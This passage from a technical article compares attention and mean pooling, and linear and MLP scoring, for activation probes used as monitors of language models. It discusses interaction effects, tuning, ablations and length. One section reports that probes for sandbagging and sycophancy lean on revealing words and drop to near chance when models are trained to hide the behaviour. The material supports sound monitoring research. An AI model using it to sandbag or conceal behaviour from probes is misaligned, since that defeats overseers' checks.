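The pooling gain is the improvement from replacing the mean with attention while the scoring function stays fixed. The scoring gain is the improvement from replacing the linear scorer with an MLP while the pooling stays fixed. Each gain has two values, because there are two settings in which to measure it. The interaction is the difference between them:

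interaction = (pooling gain with MLP scoring) − (pooling gain with linear scoring)

Subtracting the scoring gain under mean pooling from the scoring gain under attention also gives the interaction. If the interaction is zero, the combined gain is the sum of the two separate gains. If it is positive, each change helps more when the other is present, and if it is negative, each helps less because their effects partly overlap.

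The AUROCs in this example are invented:

| | Mean pooling | Attention pooling | Pooling gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scoring | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| MLP scoring | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Scoring gain | 0.01 | 0.02 | Interaction: 0.01 |

If attention is added first, pooling accounts for 0.05 of the 0.07 total gain and scoring for 0.02. If the MLP is added first, pooling accounts for 0.06 and scoring for 0.01. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average them, which gives 0.055 for pooling and 0.015 for scoring. These averages are called Shapley values in game theory. They give each change half of the interaction, so they still add up to 0.07.

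The averages can mislead when the interaction is large. Suppose the four AUROCs were 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96. The average gain from each change would be 0.03, which suggests that the probe needs both changes, but either one alone would bring 0.05 of the total 0.06. A paper should therefore report all four AUROCs and not only the averages.

The interaction also depends on the measure. In the first example, attention halves the distance to a perfect AUROC, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the MLP alone reduces it by a tenth, to 0.09. The full probe would have an AUROC of 0.96 if the gains added, and 0.955 (a distance of 0.045) if the two reductions multiplied. A result of 0.957 would be a slightly negative interaction relative to the additive prediction and a slightly positive one relative to the multiplicative prediction. An operator who cares about the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate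 should use that rate throughout the calculation, because the split may be quite different.

Small interactions are hard to measure. If the four AUROCs have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.005, the standard error is 0.007 for a single gain and 0.010 for the interaction, which depends on all four results. The interaction in the first example would then be no larger than its standard error. The averaged gains are more precise, with a standard error of 0.005. In practice, the errors are correlated because all four probes score the same test texts. Resampling the texts and recomputing all four AUROCs each time accounts for this.

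### Giving the linear probes a fair chance

Equal tuning means giving every design the same number of attempts to find settings that suit it, even if those settings differ between designs. When McKenzie and colleagues tuned each probe separately, the learning rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0005 for the attention probe and to 0.0001 for the mean-pooled probe.

Kramár and colleagues instead list a single training recipe of 1,000 AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. AdamW rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate per step, so most weights could end up only about 0.1 from their random starting values. That may be enough to train a network with many parameters that can change together, but too little to train a single direction.

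Their results across random seeds also suggest that the linear probe was undertrained. A mean-pooled logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one best solution, so fully trained runs should agree whatever the seed. But on the short public datasets, the best seed of the linear probe beat its median seed by an average of 0.014 AUROC, twice the difference for the attention probe. A linear probe that varies this much with the seed probably needs longer training or a solver such as LBFGS before it can serve as a baseline.

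Picking the best of many seeds favours designs whose results vary a lot from seed to seed. In the cyber tests, choosing among 100 seeds on validation data lowered the overall error by 0.2 percentage points for the mean-pooled linear probe, 0.3 for the attention probe, and 3.1 for the 20-head rolling probe with MultiMax pooling. The gap between the linear and attention probes hardly changed, from about 2.6 points between the median seeds to 2.65 between the selected ones. Reporting the median over the same number of seeds for all four probes would avoid this bias.

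### Checks on the learned weights

A simple check is to retrain every probe on a single position, such as the last token. With only one position, learned pooling can't help, so if an attention probe with linear scoring still beats the linear probe, the two must differ in something else, most likely the optimiser or the penalty on large weights.

An attention probe with an MLP can still outperform a linear probe when both use only one position, and the difference measures what nonlinear scoring adds there. Repeating the test at several positions is worthwhile because the result applies only to the chosen one. For example, a weighted sum may be enough to extract the evidence from the last token but not from earlier tokens.

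Other checks keep all the tokens but replace the learned weights with something simpler.

| Replacement for the learned weights | What it means if the probe does just as well |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, with the scorer retrained | Learned pooling adds nothing to the mean |
| A random, fixed query, with the scorer retrained | Uneven weights may help, but training the query doesn't |
| The learned weights, shuffled among the tokens of each text | It doesn't matter which tokens get the most weight |
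| Weights from position alone, with the scorer retrained | The probe needs to know where to look, not what the tokens contain |

Retraining matters in the first row because an attention probe given equal weights after training can perform worse than an ordinary mean-pooled probe. Training with attention does little to correct the scores of low-weight tokens, and equal weights make those scores count as much as the others. Equal weights without retraining still show how much the trained probe relies on its attention weights.

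A random query needs the right scale, because a very short vector gives almost equal weights and a very long one puts nearly all the weight on one token. Scaling the query so that its weights have the same entropy as the learned weights avoids both problems. With several heads, random queries produce several averages of the text, each with its own value vector. The probe may then do better just because it has more numbers to work with.

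Shuffling the attention weights turns attention into a noisy version of the mean. For the earlier text with scores −1, −1, 4 and −1, the output is 3.35 when the weight of 0.87 falls on the third token and −0.78 when it falls on any other. The average output over the four positions is 0.25, which is the mean of the scores.

Fixing the query at zero in EleutherAI's design leaves only the position bias p, so the weights depend only on position. This probe might do well on Bajwa and Poesio's sycophantic replies, which share a template, but it would probably fail on freely written ones.

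A learned position bias can also behave differently on longer texts. With p = 0.01, the last token of a 100-token text gets only 2.7 times the weight of the first, so the probe is close to mean pooling. In a 1,000-token text, the ratio is about 22,000, and the probe in effect uses only the last few hundred tokens.

### Breaking results down by length

If attention helps by preventing dilution, its gain over mean pooling should grow with text length. There is no comparable reason to expect a nonlinear scorer to help more on longer texts. An experimenter can test this by grouping texts by length and computing the four AUROCs within each group. A max-pooled probe's score also tends to rise with length, so if harmful texts happen to be longer than harmless ones, the probe can rank them well partly for that reason. Grouping by length removes this misleading advantage.

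The hallucination tests in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* show how hard it is to isolate the effect of length. The comparison between mean and max pooling at each length is well matched, because both detectors had the same kind of network and the same tuning budget, but the comparison between the two lengths is not as well matched.

| Model | Lead of max over mean pooling, 256-token limit | Lead, 1,024-token limit |
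|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 points | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8.1 points | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.8 points | 4.6 |

The lead grew on two of the three models. But the longer answers came from different prompts and had a different share of hallucinations. At the higher limit, the training sets for the two larger models contained only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers. The paper warns against attributing the changes to length alone.

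A cleaner test keeps the original text and its label and adds harmless material around it, as the long Gemini prompts did. This test is still imperfect because the monitored model's attention also has to carry information across the added text. If the activations inside the harmful request change, they also become harder to score.

### Telltale words

Learned pooling can also raise AUROC by finding words that give the label away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probes depend on such words when detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model), sycophancy and bias. The texts contained evidence of the behaviour, for example in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

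The team also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, they reached 0.51, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89.

The abstract reports these figures for "linear probes" without naming a pooling rule, so they don't show whether learned weights depend on such evidence more than the mean does. There is reason to suspect they do. Suppose half of the system prompts tell the model to answer badly. A max-pooled or attention probe can separate the two groups by giving a high score to one revealing word, which mean pooling would dilute. The pooling gain would be real, but a keyword search could have achieved much the same result.

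Relying on revealing words is acceptable for some monitors. A user who requests attack code has to describe it, and the probe is meant to detect that description. This reliance becomes a serious problem when the monitor is meant to catch a model that conceals what it is doing, because the revealing words will be missing.

Rerunning all four probes without the revealing tokens would show which gain depends on them. Excluding these tokens only from the pooling leaves in any information that later tokens absorbed from them through attention. Deleting them from the input and rerunning the model removes that information too, but the model may then no longer show the behaviour.

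It would also help to run the four probes on the vectors that enter the model's first layer, which depend on each token's identity but not its context. If attention pooling beats mean pooling by as much there as in the middle of the model, recognising individual tokens is enough to explain the pooling gain.

Training data can contribute to the problem. McKenzie and colleagues removed training messages dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial", but a phrase like "minor wound" could still lower the probe's score when the situation was dangerous.

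### Is choosing tokens a nonlinear readout?

In the four-probe design, learned token weights count as pooling, but they could also count as part of the readout. McKenzie and colleagues include the attention probe among their linear probes and say its weights come from a learned linear function. This is a sensible description of the parts, since the value vector and the query are each a single direction and, once the weights are known, each token adds a linear term, αⱼ(v·xⱼ), to the total. An attention probe that beats the mean therefore doesn't show that any token encodes the concept in a way a weighted sum can't recover.

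The output as a whole is not linear, however, because the weights themselves depend on the activations, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The two-token case showed this as a product of two readings, and longer texts behave the same way. Write aⱼ = q·xⱼ for the logit of token j, sⱼ = v·xⱼ for its score and ā for the average logit. When the logits are small, the softmax weight is close to (1 + aⱼ − ā)/n, so

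S ≈ (1/n) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (aⱼ − ā)·sⱼ

The first term is the mean-pooled linear probe. The second is the covariance between logits and scores across the text, which is positive when high-scoring tokens also have high logits. With scores of −1, −1, 4 and −1, a logit of 0.3 on the third token and logits of 0 on the others, the formula gives 0.53, and the exact output is 0.55.

The same sum is also the plain mean of sⱼ + (aⱼ − ā)·sⱼ over tokens. If ā varies little between texts, each of these terms is a quadratic function of one token's activation. An attention probe with a linear scorer can therefore do almost the same thing as a mean-pooled probe with a nonlinear scorer, and whether the label "pooling" applies depends partly on how one writes the formula.

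An MLP can also imitate token selection. Passing the scores −1, −1, 4 and −1 through a ReLU gives 0, 0, 4 and 0, which raises the mean from 0.25 to 1. The hidden unit stops the irrelevant tokens from lowering the mean, without using an attention query. If this happens in an experiment, the MLP's advantage would be smaller under attention pooling than under mean pooling, so the interaction between pooling and scoring would be negative.

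The one-position test is a workable way to separate the two gains. It counts a gain that requires at least two tokens as pooling and a gain that remains with one token as scoring. By this rule, the attention probe's advantage is a pooling gain, which is the more useful label for a developer deciding what to build. Because of the objection, though, a researcher studying the model can conclude from that advantage only that two linear readings per token were enough, not that a single linear reading of the text's activations would have been.

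The rule is less informative for a mean-pooled MLP applied to many tokens, because the MLP's gain may come from better scores, from suppressing irrelevant tokens, or both. Comparing its gain on full texts with its gain at single positions would give some indication of the source.

### Which cells the main studies filled

None of the studies below reports all four probes under one protocol. He et al. come closest, but their MLP probe applies attention only within sliding windows. A number from one row cannot fill a gap in another, because the studies differ in models, data and tuning.

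| Study | Linear, mean | Linear, attention | Nonlinear, mean | Nonlinear, attention | Other pooling rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Last token, maximum, softmax, rolling means |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Yes | Yes | No | No | Last token |
| EleutherAI | Yes | Yes, with 1, 2 and 8 heads | No | No | Last token |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Moving average, last token after a question |
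| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only within windows | Softmax, windows |
| Kramár and colleagues, cyber tests | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the query also reading the MLP | Moving average, MultiMax, rolling attention |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on the averaged vector | No | None |
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | No | No | Yes, before and after averaging | No | Maximum of each feature |
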